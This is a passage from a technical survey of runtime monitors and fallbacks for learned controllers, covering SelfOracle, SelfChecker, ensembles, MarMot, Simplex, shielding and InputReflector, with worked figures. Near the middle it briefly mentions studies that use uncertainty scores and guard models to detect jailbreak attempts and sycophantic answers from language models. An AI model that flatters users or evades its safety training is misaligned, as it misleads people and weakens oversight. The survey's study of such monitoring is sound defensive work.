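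The 77% came with many false alarms. In altered weather, the tool raised an alarm in 12% of the windows that were not followed by a failure, and only 28% of its alarms preceded a failure. In normal weather, the false-alarm rate was 4.6%. The paper's introduction reports a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but that rate does not match the paper's detailed results.

The study's other well-known figure, that SelfOracle can predict failures up to six seconds ahead, also needs careful interpretation. The researchers were surprised that its predictions were only slightly worse at that distance. They suggest this may be partly because the weather on the tracks worsened gradually, in which case an alarm six seconds early may have been a reaction to the rain.

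SelfOracle doesn't examine the steering network and is connected to it only through their shared training images. If bad training has left the network unable to take left-hand bends, a sunny road can still resemble those images until the car starts to leave the lane.

### Agreement among layers: SelfChecker

SelfChecker, the tool by Xiao and colleagues, does look inside the network. An image passes through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Earlier research had found that a network can reach the right class in one of its inner layers and then lose it by the last. SelfChecker looks for such disagreements:

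1. For each layer and each class, the tool collects the layer's outputs on the training images of that class. It then estimates how densely these outputs lie around any given point.
2. For a new image, it finds the class with the highest density at each layer's output. This is the layer's inferred class.
3. It computes an agreement score δ, the number of selected layers whose inferred class matches the network's final answer, divided by the number of selected layers.
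4. It raises an alarm if δ is below 0.5.

The density in the first step comes from a method called kernel density estimation. In the simplest case, with one number per layer and m training examples x₁, …, xₘ, the density at x is

f(x) = (1/mh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

where K is a bell curve and h sets its width. Each training example adds a small bell curve centred on itself, so the density is high where many examples lie close together.

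Xiao and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 6 that a network reads as a 1. The inferred classes of the network's three layers are 1, 6 and 6, so δ is 1/3 and the tool raises an alarm. It can also suggest 6 instead.

The threshold is fixed at 0.5, and tuning consists of selecting layers. For each class, the tool tries every combination of layers on a validation set and keeps the one that best balances missed errors against false alarms. A second check, using the layers best at suggesting corrections, can then cancel or add an alarm.

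SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones across ten combinations of an image dataset and a network. The rates varied widely, from 42% to 84% of wrong predictions and from 0.2% to 7.1% of correct ones. SelfOracle flagged only 11% of the wrong predictions, but it was designed for video of a road, not for unrelated photographs. The gap was smaller on recorded drives, where SelfChecker caught 99% of the anomalies with DAVE-2 and SelfOracle caught 77%.

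SelfChecker relies on its inputs resembling the training data. In heavy snow, a layer's output might lie far from the training examples of every class. One class would still have the highest density, but that might be only weak evidence that the input belongs to that class.

### Disagreement among networks: ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that have the same design and the same training data but started training from different random weights. On familiar roads they have all learned to give similar angles. Elsewhere the training data did not determine their outputs, and they are freer to differ. The score is the standard deviation of the M outputs O₁, …, O_M around their mean Ō:

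u = √((1/M) Σ (Oᵢ − Ō)²)

| Road | Angles from five networks | Mean angle | Score u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2.8°, 2.9°, 3.0°, 3.1°, 3.2° | 3.0° | 0.14° |
| Snowy | −4°, 1°, 3°, 6°, 9° | 3.0° | 4.4° |

The car would steer by the same mean angle in both cases, but in the snow the networks are close to guessing.

Training and running many networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. It runs the same image through the network repeatedly, switching off a different random few per cent of the neurons each time, and takes the standard deviation of the results.

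Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both methods with SelfOracle on recordings of 265 simulated failures, some caused by bad weather and the others by deliberately faulty steering networks. They set each threshold the way SelfOracle does, by fitting a gamma distribution to scores from normal drives. They ranked the monitors by an F₃ score, 10PR/(9P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are right and R is the share of failures caught. The score gives R much more weight than P because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

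| Monitor | Failures caught (R) | Alarms that were right (P) | F₃ | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 90% | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 76% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75% | 12.8 ms |

The ensemble of five did nearly as well as the ensemble of 50 and was the fastest monitor in the comparison. SelfOracle did much worse on the faulty networks, with an F₃ score of 57%, than in extreme weather, where it scored 92%. That fits its design, since it scores the images and not the network.

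These figures probably overstate how well all the monitors perform. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on drives in normal weather, which partly explains why 60% of SelfOracle's alarms were correct in their test and only 28% in its original test. They also reported each monitor's results at the threshold where it performed best.

If the training data contain the same mistake throughout, all the networks in an ensemble can learn it and agree on the wrong angle.

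### Consistency under changed inputs: MarMot

The fourth mechanism comes from metamorphic testing, a way to test software without knowing the right output. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, apply this idea while the car is driving. Their monitor, MarMot, mirrors the camera image from left to right and runs the steering network on the mirrored copy, without sending the result to the wheels. If the network outputs an angle s for the original, it should output −s for the copy. With s′ as its actual output for the copy, the score is

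u = |−s − s′|

Suppose the network steers 5° to the right on the original and 1° to the left on the copy. With right as positive, s is 5 and s′ is −1, so the score is 4°. MarMot can also darken or blur the image, raise its contrast, or add noise, none of which should change the steering angle. Each check needs only one extra run of the network.

The researchers recorded seven normal laps and set the threshold at 1.1 times the highest score from those laps. They could not fit a gamma curve to every monitor's scores because some did not follow any standard distribution.

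A network can pass the check and still give the wrong steering angle. For example, a broken network that always steers straight ahead gets a perfect score of zero, even in a sharp bend.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a small rover that follows coloured tape around two indoor circuits, and on recordings of DAVE-2 in a simulator. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor flagged before they happened, given as a range where the two circuits differed.

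| Monitor | Rover, faulty network | Rover, corrupted images | Simulator, faulty network | Simulator, bad weather or light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 100% | 35–65% | 43% | 54% |
| MarMot, raised contrast | 77% | 4–6% | 88% | 17% |
| SelfOracle, best original version | 0% | 9–10% | 79% | 100% |
| Ensemble of ten | 33–53% | 31–37% | 22% | 26% |
| Dropout, 16 runs | 33–50% | 0% | 46% | 17% |

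The mirrored-image monitor gave the best results on the rover, but SelfOracle did much better than it in the simulator. The 100% in the first column is partly due to the monitors having more time to detect a faulty network, since an alarm at any point in the recording counted. With faulty networks, the rover drove for 20 to 40 seconds on average before leaving the track, compared with about five to seven seconds with corrupted images.

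The ensembles did badly here, although they came first in the study by Grewal and colleagues, which used some of the same simulator recordings. How the researchers built the ensembles may partly explain this. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without a failure. Ayerdi and colleagues monitored each faulty network with an ensemble of ten networks that had the same type of fault, and those may well agree with each other when they are wrong. This difference can't explain the poor result in bad weather. The choice of threshold can't fully explain that result either, because the ensemble also did worse than SelfOracle there on a measure that covers all thresholds (0.73 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

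An engineer who reads only one of these studies would pick the wrong monitor for the other's test.

### When most alarms are false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false, as in the earlier example with 1.2% wrong refunds, and the exact share depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on a share r of its inputs, and the monitor flags a share t of the wrong predictions and a share f of the correct ones. The share of alarms that are right is then

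rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

With SelfChecker's average rates, t is 0.6056 and f is 0.0204. For 10,000 predictions, this gives:

| Model's error rate | Wrong predictions | Wrong and flagged | Correct but flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 606 | 184 | 77% |
| 1% | 100 | 61 | 202 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 204 | 3% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. As the model improves, it makes fewer errors for the monitor to find, while the number of correct predictions that could set off a false alarm hardly changes. At a model error rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.06%, about 1/34 of its current value, for half the alarms to be right.

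The problem is worse for video, where a false alarm rate of 2.04% at 20 images a second means one false alarm every two and a half seconds on average. This is a good reason to average scores over several images, as SelfOracle and MarMot do.

The calculation assumes that t and f stay the same when the model changes, but they may not. The most accurate network in Xiao and colleagues' study read 99.36% of handwritten digits correctly. SelfChecker flagged 62.5% of the network's errors and only 0.23% of its correct answers, so about 64% of the alarms were right. Using the average rates, the calculation would have given 16%. Engineers should therefore measure both rates on the model they intend to release, using inputs that follow its operational profile.

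That measurement is hard because errors are rare, which is also why most of the alarms are false. The digit network made only 64 errors on 10,000 test images, and SelfChecker caught 40 of them. With so few errors, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%. For a model that errs once in 1,000 inputs, engineers would need around 64,000 labelled inputs to get an equally rough estimate.

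Whether 3% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. A clerk may find it worthwhile to read 35 conversations to find one wrong refund if the refunds are large, but a car that brakes hard 35 times for each real danger is itself dangerous.

### A replication in 2024

Most results so far come from the people who built the tools. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu, Gopinath and a fourth researcher tried to reproduce SelfChecker and a second tool, DeepInfer, and compared both with a third, Prophecy. All three use a trained network's internals to predict whether its answer is wrong.

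- DeepInfer works backwards through the network, from a condition on the output to conditions on the inputs. At runtime it counts how many of these conditions a new input violates, and compares the violations with thresholds from a validation set.
- Prophecy uses decision trees to learn rules about neuron values that separate correct from incorrect answers. Each layer's rules give a verdict, and the majority decides.

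In the replication, SelfChecker's results held up on the one network its developers had released. It flagged 64.0% of wrong predictions and 3.0% of correct ones, compared with 61.9% and 2.0% in the original paper. DeepInfer's results matched for the networks on diabetes and house prices, but not for those on bank marketing and credit risk. The replication team traced some of the problems to scripts that read precomputed values from a file and to a missing branch in the code.

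Moving the tools to new kinds of data was harder. Only Prophecy ran on both images and tables of numbers without changes. SelfChecker, previously tested on images, crashed on tables, and DeepInfer, previously tested on tables, crashed on images. Pinconschi and colleagues got both tools to run by changing SelfChecker's density estimate and moving DeepInfer's conditions from the input to an inner layer.

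To compare the tools, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. In the formula, TP is the number of wrong predictions that a tool flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of correct predictions it flags, and TN the number it leaves alone:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The SelfChecker replication had 1,251 true positives, 704 false negatives, 239 false positives and 7,806 true negatives, which gives a coefficient of 0.68.

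| Tool | Average correlation on tables | Correlation on images | Peak memory on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.62 | 29 GB |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.68 | 41 GB |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 | 4 GB |

Prophecy did poorly on images because the image network was so accurate on its training data that Prophecy had few errors to learn from. Its correlation rose to 0.50 when it learned from a balanced set of correct and incorrect predictions.

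The averages on tabular data include some very bad individual results. DeepInfer marked every answer from three networks as correct. SelfChecker flagged all the wrong answers from one bank-marketing network, but also 85% of the right ones.

SelfChecker used up to 41 gigabytes of memory to prepare the monitor for a network whose 2.9 million weights take up only about 12 megabytes. It used about 7 gigabytes while checking new images, which is still a lot for a computer in a car.

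The comparison between the tools is less reliable than the attempt to reproduce their results. All three should have checked the same predictions, but the counts of wrong predictions don't agree. According to the description of the networks, one bank-marketing network made 202 wrong predictions, but the results imply 538 for SelfChecker, 648 for DeepInfer and 232 for Prophecy. On images, DeepInfer's results imply 4,401 wrong predictions, although the network made 1,955. DeepInfer's slight lead on tabular data may therefore come from these inconsistent counts.

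### Newer vision and language models

The older tests used small networks, and their ranking of the methods has not held up well on newer models. *ViLU* (2025) tested error predictors on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. On 13 datasets, a simple score called MCM, which reflects how clearly the best label beats the others, did better than the more complex methods Doctor and Rel-U. *ViLU* attributes this to those two methods' reliance on classifiers trained for one task, whose confidence is generally a worse guide to their accuracy than that of large pretrained models. So a newer model's own confidence can be a reasonable starting point, even though VGG-16's was a poor guide. Error predictors that learn from data, including the paper's own, did better than MCM.

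Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) note in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that no single method for detecting unfamiliar inputs does best on every measure in OpenOOD, a standard set of tests. They propose using two scores with separate thresholds, so that a system accepts a prediction only if the input looks familiar and the model looks confident. One of their experiments illustrates why a single score may not be enough. Training a classifier on images with patches pasted in from other images made it better at recognising unfamiliar inputs but made its confidence less reliable on familiar ones.

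Two scores gave better results than one, partly because one of the measures that Li and colleagues use is calculated with the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so adding a second score can never lower it. The unfamiliarity score helped when the new inputs were very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of photographs, but added little when they were photographs of similar objects.

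*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops uncertainty scores for models that answer questions about images, and uses them to detect made-up answers and attempts to get around a model's safety training. In a side experiment on a small classifier of digits and traffic signs, these scores matched or beat an ensemble of five networks and dropout with 100 runs at detecting unfamiliar and deliberately misleading images. That experiment does not show how an ensemble of large models would perform, and running five of them for every answer would take a lot of computation.

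Language models need different scores because their output is a long text. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) adds measures of unfamiliarity to guard models, which are language models that judge whether a response is acceptable. One of these measures is perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the words of a text poorly. It works well when many words in a response are unusual, as in a sycophantic answer full of flattery. It would probably not be high for a wrong refund in ordinary wording.

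That study compared six methods on models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and all six caught more bad responses as model size increased. According to the paper, much larger commercial models should do better still. Most of the scores in these newer studies differ from the four older mechanisms, so these studies provide little evidence of how well SelfChecker or MarMot would work on a current model. A team considering these monitors should first test several on recorded failures of its own system, with the model's plain confidence, if it has one, as a baseline.

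## What the system does when a monitor raises an alarm

An alarm during a run helps only if the system then does something different. Responses can range from writing a line in a log to stopping the system completely.

| Response | Lane-keeping car in heavy rain | Refund agent with a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Saves the camera images for engineers | Saves the conversation for a later check |
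| Warn a person | Sounds a chime for the driver | Sends a clerk a message |
| Abstain | Withholds the network's steering angle | Leaves the decision to a clerk |
| Correct the input | Uses the result for a similar, clearer image | Asks the customer to confirm the order number |
| Alter the action | Limits the speed | Cuts the refund to the price paid |
| Switch to a fallback | Lets a simpler controller steer, slowly | Sends the customer to an ordinary web form |
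| Stop | Brakes to a standstill | Suspends all refunds |

Stopping the system can prevent more harm than logging the alarm, but it also makes a false alarm more disruptive. Some responses also require a person or another system to take over. A refund agent can abstain because a clerk can decide the next day, but a moving car always needs a steering angle, so if the network abstains, something else has to steer.

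*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) combined several of these responses in a driving simulator. Like SelfOracle, it scores each camera image by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. If the score is between 0.050 and 0.055, the system waits for it to fall again. From 0.055 it warns the driver, from 0.059 it also slows the car, and from 0.069 it brakes to a stop and then hands control to the driver.

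Overall, these responses prevented 87% to 89% of the predicted failures, depending on the steering network, but a failure that the monitor misses triggers no response at all. Multiplying the share predicted by the share of those prevented gives the share of all failures prevented. These are the results for the best type of autoencoder:

| Steering network | Failures predicted | Predicted failures prevented | All failures prevented | Alarms that were right |
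|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 93% | 91% | 85% | 26% |
| DAVE-2 | 83% | 88% | 73% | 37% |
| Epoch | 80% | 89% | 71% | 40% |

Hussain and colleagues argue that the responses also cover conditions they did not test, because the system always carries them out. That holds only if the unfamiliar condition raises the score. The emergency brake may also come late. The score measures how strange the image is, not how much road the car has left, and most collisions in their experiments happened at scores above 0.069, where braking begins.

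### How early the alarm has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. It needs half a second to switch to its backup controller, which then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 6) = 12.5 + 52.1 ≈ 65 metres

At 25 metres per second the car covers 65 metres in 2.6 seconds, so an alarm 2.6 seconds before it would reach the lorry is just early enough. If the alarm comes two seconds before, the lorry is only 50 metres away. The car travels 12.5 metres before it starts braking, has 37.5 metres left, and hits the lorry at √(25² − 2 × 6 × 37.5), or about 13 metres per second (48 km/h).

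The result depends heavily on the road surface and on whether the system or a driver brakes. The table below also includes a wet road, where the car decelerates at 4 m/s², and a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react, as Ul Haq and colleagues assumed.

| Who brakes | Road | Distance needed | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller | Dry | 65 m | 2.6 s |
| Backup controller | Wet | 91 m | 3.6 s |
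| Driver | Dry | 120 m | 4.8 s |
| Driver | Wet | 146 m | 5.8 s |

The main SelfOracle test counted an alarm as a success only if it came at least four seconds ahead. At this speed, four seconds would be enough time for the backup controller but not for the driver. Hussain and colleagues found that predictions improved as the car got closer to trouble, but less time was left to act, so waiting for a more reliable alarm can make things worse.

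### The Simplex architecture

A system built on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, switches to its backup based on whether the backup can still recover. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify.

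1. The fast program may rearrange the list, but a small verified component keeps it from adding, deleting or changing any item.
2. A timer limits how long it may take.
3. If it finishes in time, the verified component goes through the list once to check the order.
4. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list.

The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is. A steering command can't be checked this way, because nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is right. In Sha's solution, the system checks where the command would take it. It rejects the command if the result might be unstable, and otherwise accepts it without knowing whether it is right.

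Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on this family of methods, divide the architecture into a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and decision logic. In a car with a trained primary controller, each cycle could run like this:

1. The trained controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
2. The simple, verified backup controller computes its own action, which here is full braking.
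3. The monitor predicts where the car will be after one more cycle under the trained controller, and checks whether the backup could still stop it from there.
4. If it could, the decision logic passes on the trained controller's action. If not, it passes on the backup's.

The system runs ten cycles a second, and the car moves 2.5 metres in each. When the car is 70 metres from the lorry, one more cycle takes it to 67.5 metres, which is more than the 64.6 it needs to stop, so the trained controller stays in control. At 67 metres, one more cycle would leave only 64.5, so the backup has to brake now.

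Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy the safety requirement from the smaller set of states in which the system can go on satisfying it. In their example, a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour is two feet away and hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A specification monitor that raises an alarm only when a requirement is violated is therefore too late to be of use as a Simplex monitor.

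Engineers can find the recoverable states in two ways. They can compute the whole set in advance, which makes the runtime check very quick, but this computation is often intractable for complex systems. Or they can have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state in every cycle, which copes better with changing surroundings but becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Either way, they usually have to leave out some recoverable states to be safe, so the backup takes over from the trained controller earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this loss for mobile robots by switching among several backup controllers and constructing the recoverable region for the current context at runtime. In their tests, the system stayed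 safe when they injected faults and when the primary controller was a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, considers this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex and does not require the safe controller to offer equivalent functions. A car's backup only has to stop the car, so it can be simple enough to verify. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, Foo says that a simple and reliable core matters more for reliability than diversity among redundant components. An ensemble of five steering networks does not provide such a core.

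The safety argument also doesn't depend on how the trained controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore change the controller without repeating the verification. This is a considerable advantage over counting failure-free runs, where the count must restart after every retraining.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical systems of this type. In the first, a small neural network balances a pole at the end of a rotating arm. They approximated the states from which the backup could recover by an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x lists the two angles and their speeds and P is a matrix they computed in advance. xᵀPx is near 0 when the pole is upright and almost still, and near 1 when the backup is about to become unable to recover the pole.

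When the value reaches 1, the backup takes over and keeps control until the value falls below 0.1. Without the gap between these two thresholds, the system could switch back and forth many times a second at the boundary. In one test, somebody pushed the pole and the network drove it towards instability. The backup brought it back, and the network then resumed control.

The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, but they left the prediction out because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region and they had never seen a command carry the pendulum all the way across the gap between the two boundaries. They also varied the pendulum's physical parameters by 5% and found no point on the ellipsoid's boundary from which the backup failed. The timing margin was smaller, since a round trip through the network took up to 3.976 milliseconds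 of the 4-millisecond control cycle. If the network's answer does not arrive in time, the monitor can detect that and switch to the backup as well.

The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles, and the safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone and 1 metre per second in a closer one. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network may drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The safe controller limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

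The side zones are a weakness. The researchers kept them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They justified this partly by the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second. But they had decided not to trust the network, and the simulated attack removed that limit. One successful run at double speed is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough.

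Both systems run the trained and the safe software in separate virtual machines on one computer, so that a crash or an intruder in one cannot corrupt the other. Sha says the architecture requires this protection, and that the simple component must also run on time and work despite all the faults the designers assumed. De Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, similarly says that components that replace unsafe actions must be correct in their logic, timing and physics, because an otherwise correct command that misses its deadline can still end in a crash.

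### Shielding

A shield corrects individual actions and otherwise leaves the trained controller in charge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield before the system runs. The method combines a safety requirement, written in temporal logic, with a simplified model of the environment to form a game. In each round the environment makes a move and the system responds, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm finds all the states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does. An action is safe if it keeps the system within that set.

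Their example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything looks wrong. To put numbers on it, suppose a road consists of cells. In each step the car can reduce its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and it then moves forward by that many cells. For a car at speed 3, the shield contains these entries:

| Free cells before the cliff | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Slow down, keep speed, speed up |
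| 6 to 9 | Slow down, keep speed |
| 3 to 5 | Slow down |
| 0 to 2 | None |

With three free cells, the car can still stop by slowing to 2, then 1, then 0, which takes exactly three cells. If it keeps its speed with five cells left, it moves three cells and has two left, which is too few to stop. The shield therefore forbids keeping its speed, even though the car would still be on the road afterwards.

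At runtime, a shield can give the trained controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace the choice only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues also use shields during training, so that a system learning by trial and error doesn't have to cause an accident to learn to avoid one. For continuous quantities such as steering angles, Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that solve a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the safe action closest to the proposed one. These corrections are smoother than a sudden switch to full braking, but they take more computing.

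A table like the one above is hard to compute in advance for a crowded pavement. *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2025) presents a shield for robots that predicts where pedestrians will walk, estimates how uncertain the predictions are, and recomputes the safe states during operation. The shield achieved higher safety rates than the methods it was compared with and kept the robot further from people. Travel times were similar in two settings and longer in a third, where the pedestrians were densely packed.

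### What the guarantees assume

Both methods guarantee safety only within the engineers' model of the world. The calculation for the lorry assumes braking at 6 m/s². On the wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the backup would start braking about 65 metres from the lorry, and the car would still be moving at 14 m/s when it reached it. Worn brakes have the same effect. Engineers can use the worst braking they expect in the calculation, but then the backup intervenes 26 metres earlier than necessary whenever the road is dry.

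Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield's simplified model to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real surroundings might do. The model can leave out a lot of detail, but if ice sometimes keeps the car from slowing down and the model omits that possibility, the entry for three free cells is wrong.

The guarantees also assume that the system's estimate of its state is accurate. If a trained detector overestimates the distance to the lorry by ten metres, the verified backup brakes ten metres too late. Nesti and colleagues therefore send only the laser scanner's data to the safe part of the rover and use the camera only for the network. The safety argument then no longer depends on the trained detector, though the scanner can have blind spots too, such as a glass door. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception, so that the trained and safety components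 work together to detect objects.

### Replacing an unfamiliar input with a familiar one

Another option is to keep the trained component's task and change its input. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production*, do this with InputReflector, a tool for image classifiers. All of them had also worked on SelfChecker. Their tool handles each image in three steps:

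1. An auxiliary network turns the image into a list of numbers and measures the distance to the nearest training image.
2. If the distance is below a lower threshold, the original classifier decides as usual. If it is above an upper threshold, the tool rejects the image and raises an alarm. Anything in between counts as deviating.
3. For a deviating image, a second auxiliary network, which has learned to place images of the same class close together, finds the most similar training image. The label of that image becomes the answer.

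In one example, the classifier misclassifies a blurry photograph of a dress as a pullover. The nearest training image shows a dress, so the tool outputs "dress".

The researchers tested InputReflector with three classifiers on three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals. They blurred, brightened, zoomed or changed the contrast of the test images. The tool detected 77.19% of the deviating images and corrected 77.50% of those, or about 60% of all deviating images. Average accuracy on normal and altered images together rose from 50.08% to 84.63%. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers altered each image only until the classifier began to get it wrong.

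Retraining the classifiers with blurred images raised accuracy to 84.02%, practically the same as with InputReflector. But InputReflector leaves the original classifier unchanged and can reject an image altogether. It was also less sensitive to bad training data. When the researchers added deliberately misleading images to the extra training data, one retrained classifier's accuracy on normal images fell from 81.6% to 75.4%, while InputReflector's was 83.0%. However, InputReflector takes about three times as long to run as the retrained classifier.

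Substituting the most similar training input gives the right answer only if the difference between the two inputs doesn't affect that answer. Blurring a photo of a dress, for example, doesn't change its correct label. But if roadworks have moved the lane two metres to the left, the most similar training image may show the road before the change, and its steering angle would take the car into the barrier. On a snowy road, the substituted angle may be right because the lane hasn't moved, but the training image doesn't show that the car now needs far more room to stop. A refund agent that relied on the most similar old case would wrongly approve a return after 20 days if that case dated from before the limit was cut to 14.

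Substitution can help when the inputs have changed but the right answers have not. It does harm when the right answers have changed, and the tool cannot distinguish these cases. Its upper threshold is supposed to catch inputs that are too different, but that distinction is harder to make. In one test, digits served as foreign images for a clothing classifier. The tool had trouble separating the digit 1 from trousers, which look much like it when the contrast is altered. If the tool mistakes a digit for an odd picture of trousers, it gives an ordinary-looking answer about something that isn't clothing.

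A team that uses such a tool should therefore log the original input and count the corrections. A sudden rise in the share of corrected inputs from 1% to 10% is a sign that something real has changed, and a team that saw only the corrected inputs would miss it.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

Stopping is an obvious fallback for a rover in a corridor, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may do more damage by freezing than by continuing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no response is safe in every situation, and that the right one may be to move to the state with the least risk for the current task.

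That makes the fallback harder to design, but not impossible. A backup needs a set of states in which the system can remain safely, and Hobbs and colleagues give examples in which it keeps moving. An aircraft can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit around the object it was approaching. The system can't stay in such a state forever, since the aircraft will need fuel, so the fallback only gives it time to find a better solution. A car is also safer stopped on the hard shoulder than in the fast lane of a motorway, but to get there it needs a backup that can steer.

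Another difficulty is that a good trained controller rarely triggers the fallback, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for years until the fallback is needed. The Boeing 777 partly avoids this problem by backing up its complex normal flight controller with a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747. By Sha's account, those laws had been in use for over 25 years. Few teams have a backup with that much history, so they have to rehearse using theirs. By the rule of three, 300 realistic rehearsals without a failure support an upper bound of 1% on the backup's failure rate. Injecting faults into the primary controller, as Jäger and colleagues did, tests the switch as well as the backup.

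### Handing over to a person

A warning works only if somebody can respond to it in time. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft issued an altitude warning and then a warning to pull up. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" three times over the radio.

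At about the third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system follows the Simplex structure, with a human pilot as the primary controller. The monitor works the same way whether a person or a network is flying.

Most drivers who fail to take over are distracted, but the timing table shows that even a driver who reacts within 2.7 seconds needs almost twice as much warning as the backup. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that people also need the information and the authority to act, and a warning chime in the rain provides neither. DeepGuard's highest level rightly stops the car before asking the driver to take over. Its first warning level depends on a quick human response, as do many systems that count human supervision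 as their main safeguard.

### Interventions that come too often

People switch off a system that interferes too much. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, in which the aircraft pulls up when there is no danger, would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its developers therefore ranked doing no harm as the first requirement, not interfering as the second, and preventing collisions as the third.

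The developers also measured what pilots regard as interference. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. If drivers had the same tolerance, the backup in the lorry example could start braking between 4.1 and 2.6 seconds ahead without annoying them. A backup that always allowed for a wet road would start 3.6 seconds ahead, which is still within that window on a dry day.

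Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where failing to notice a person is much worse than reopening unnecessarily. An engineer can use the same reasoning within one system. In a car, for example, a doubtful alarm can reduce speed slightly, while only a clear loss of stopping distance triggers the brakes. *Synergistic Simplex* cites Neural Simplex, an earlier variant that reduces unnecessary fallbacks by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one.

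However, tuning can't make up for a network that steers badly in every rain shower. A well-designed backup will take over each time, so the car will be safe but nearly useless in a wet climate until engineers repair the network.

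## Repairing the model

In model repair, engineers start with a trained network and a set of inputs it gets wrong, such as 200 rainy images with bad steering angles, and change the network so that these errors disappear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, set four requirements for the result:

- Efficacy: the repaired network is right on every input in the set.
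- Generalisation: it is also right on similar inputs, such as rain on other roads.
- Locality: it behaves as before on dissimilar inputs, such as sunny roads.
- Efficiency: the repair doesn't take too much computation.

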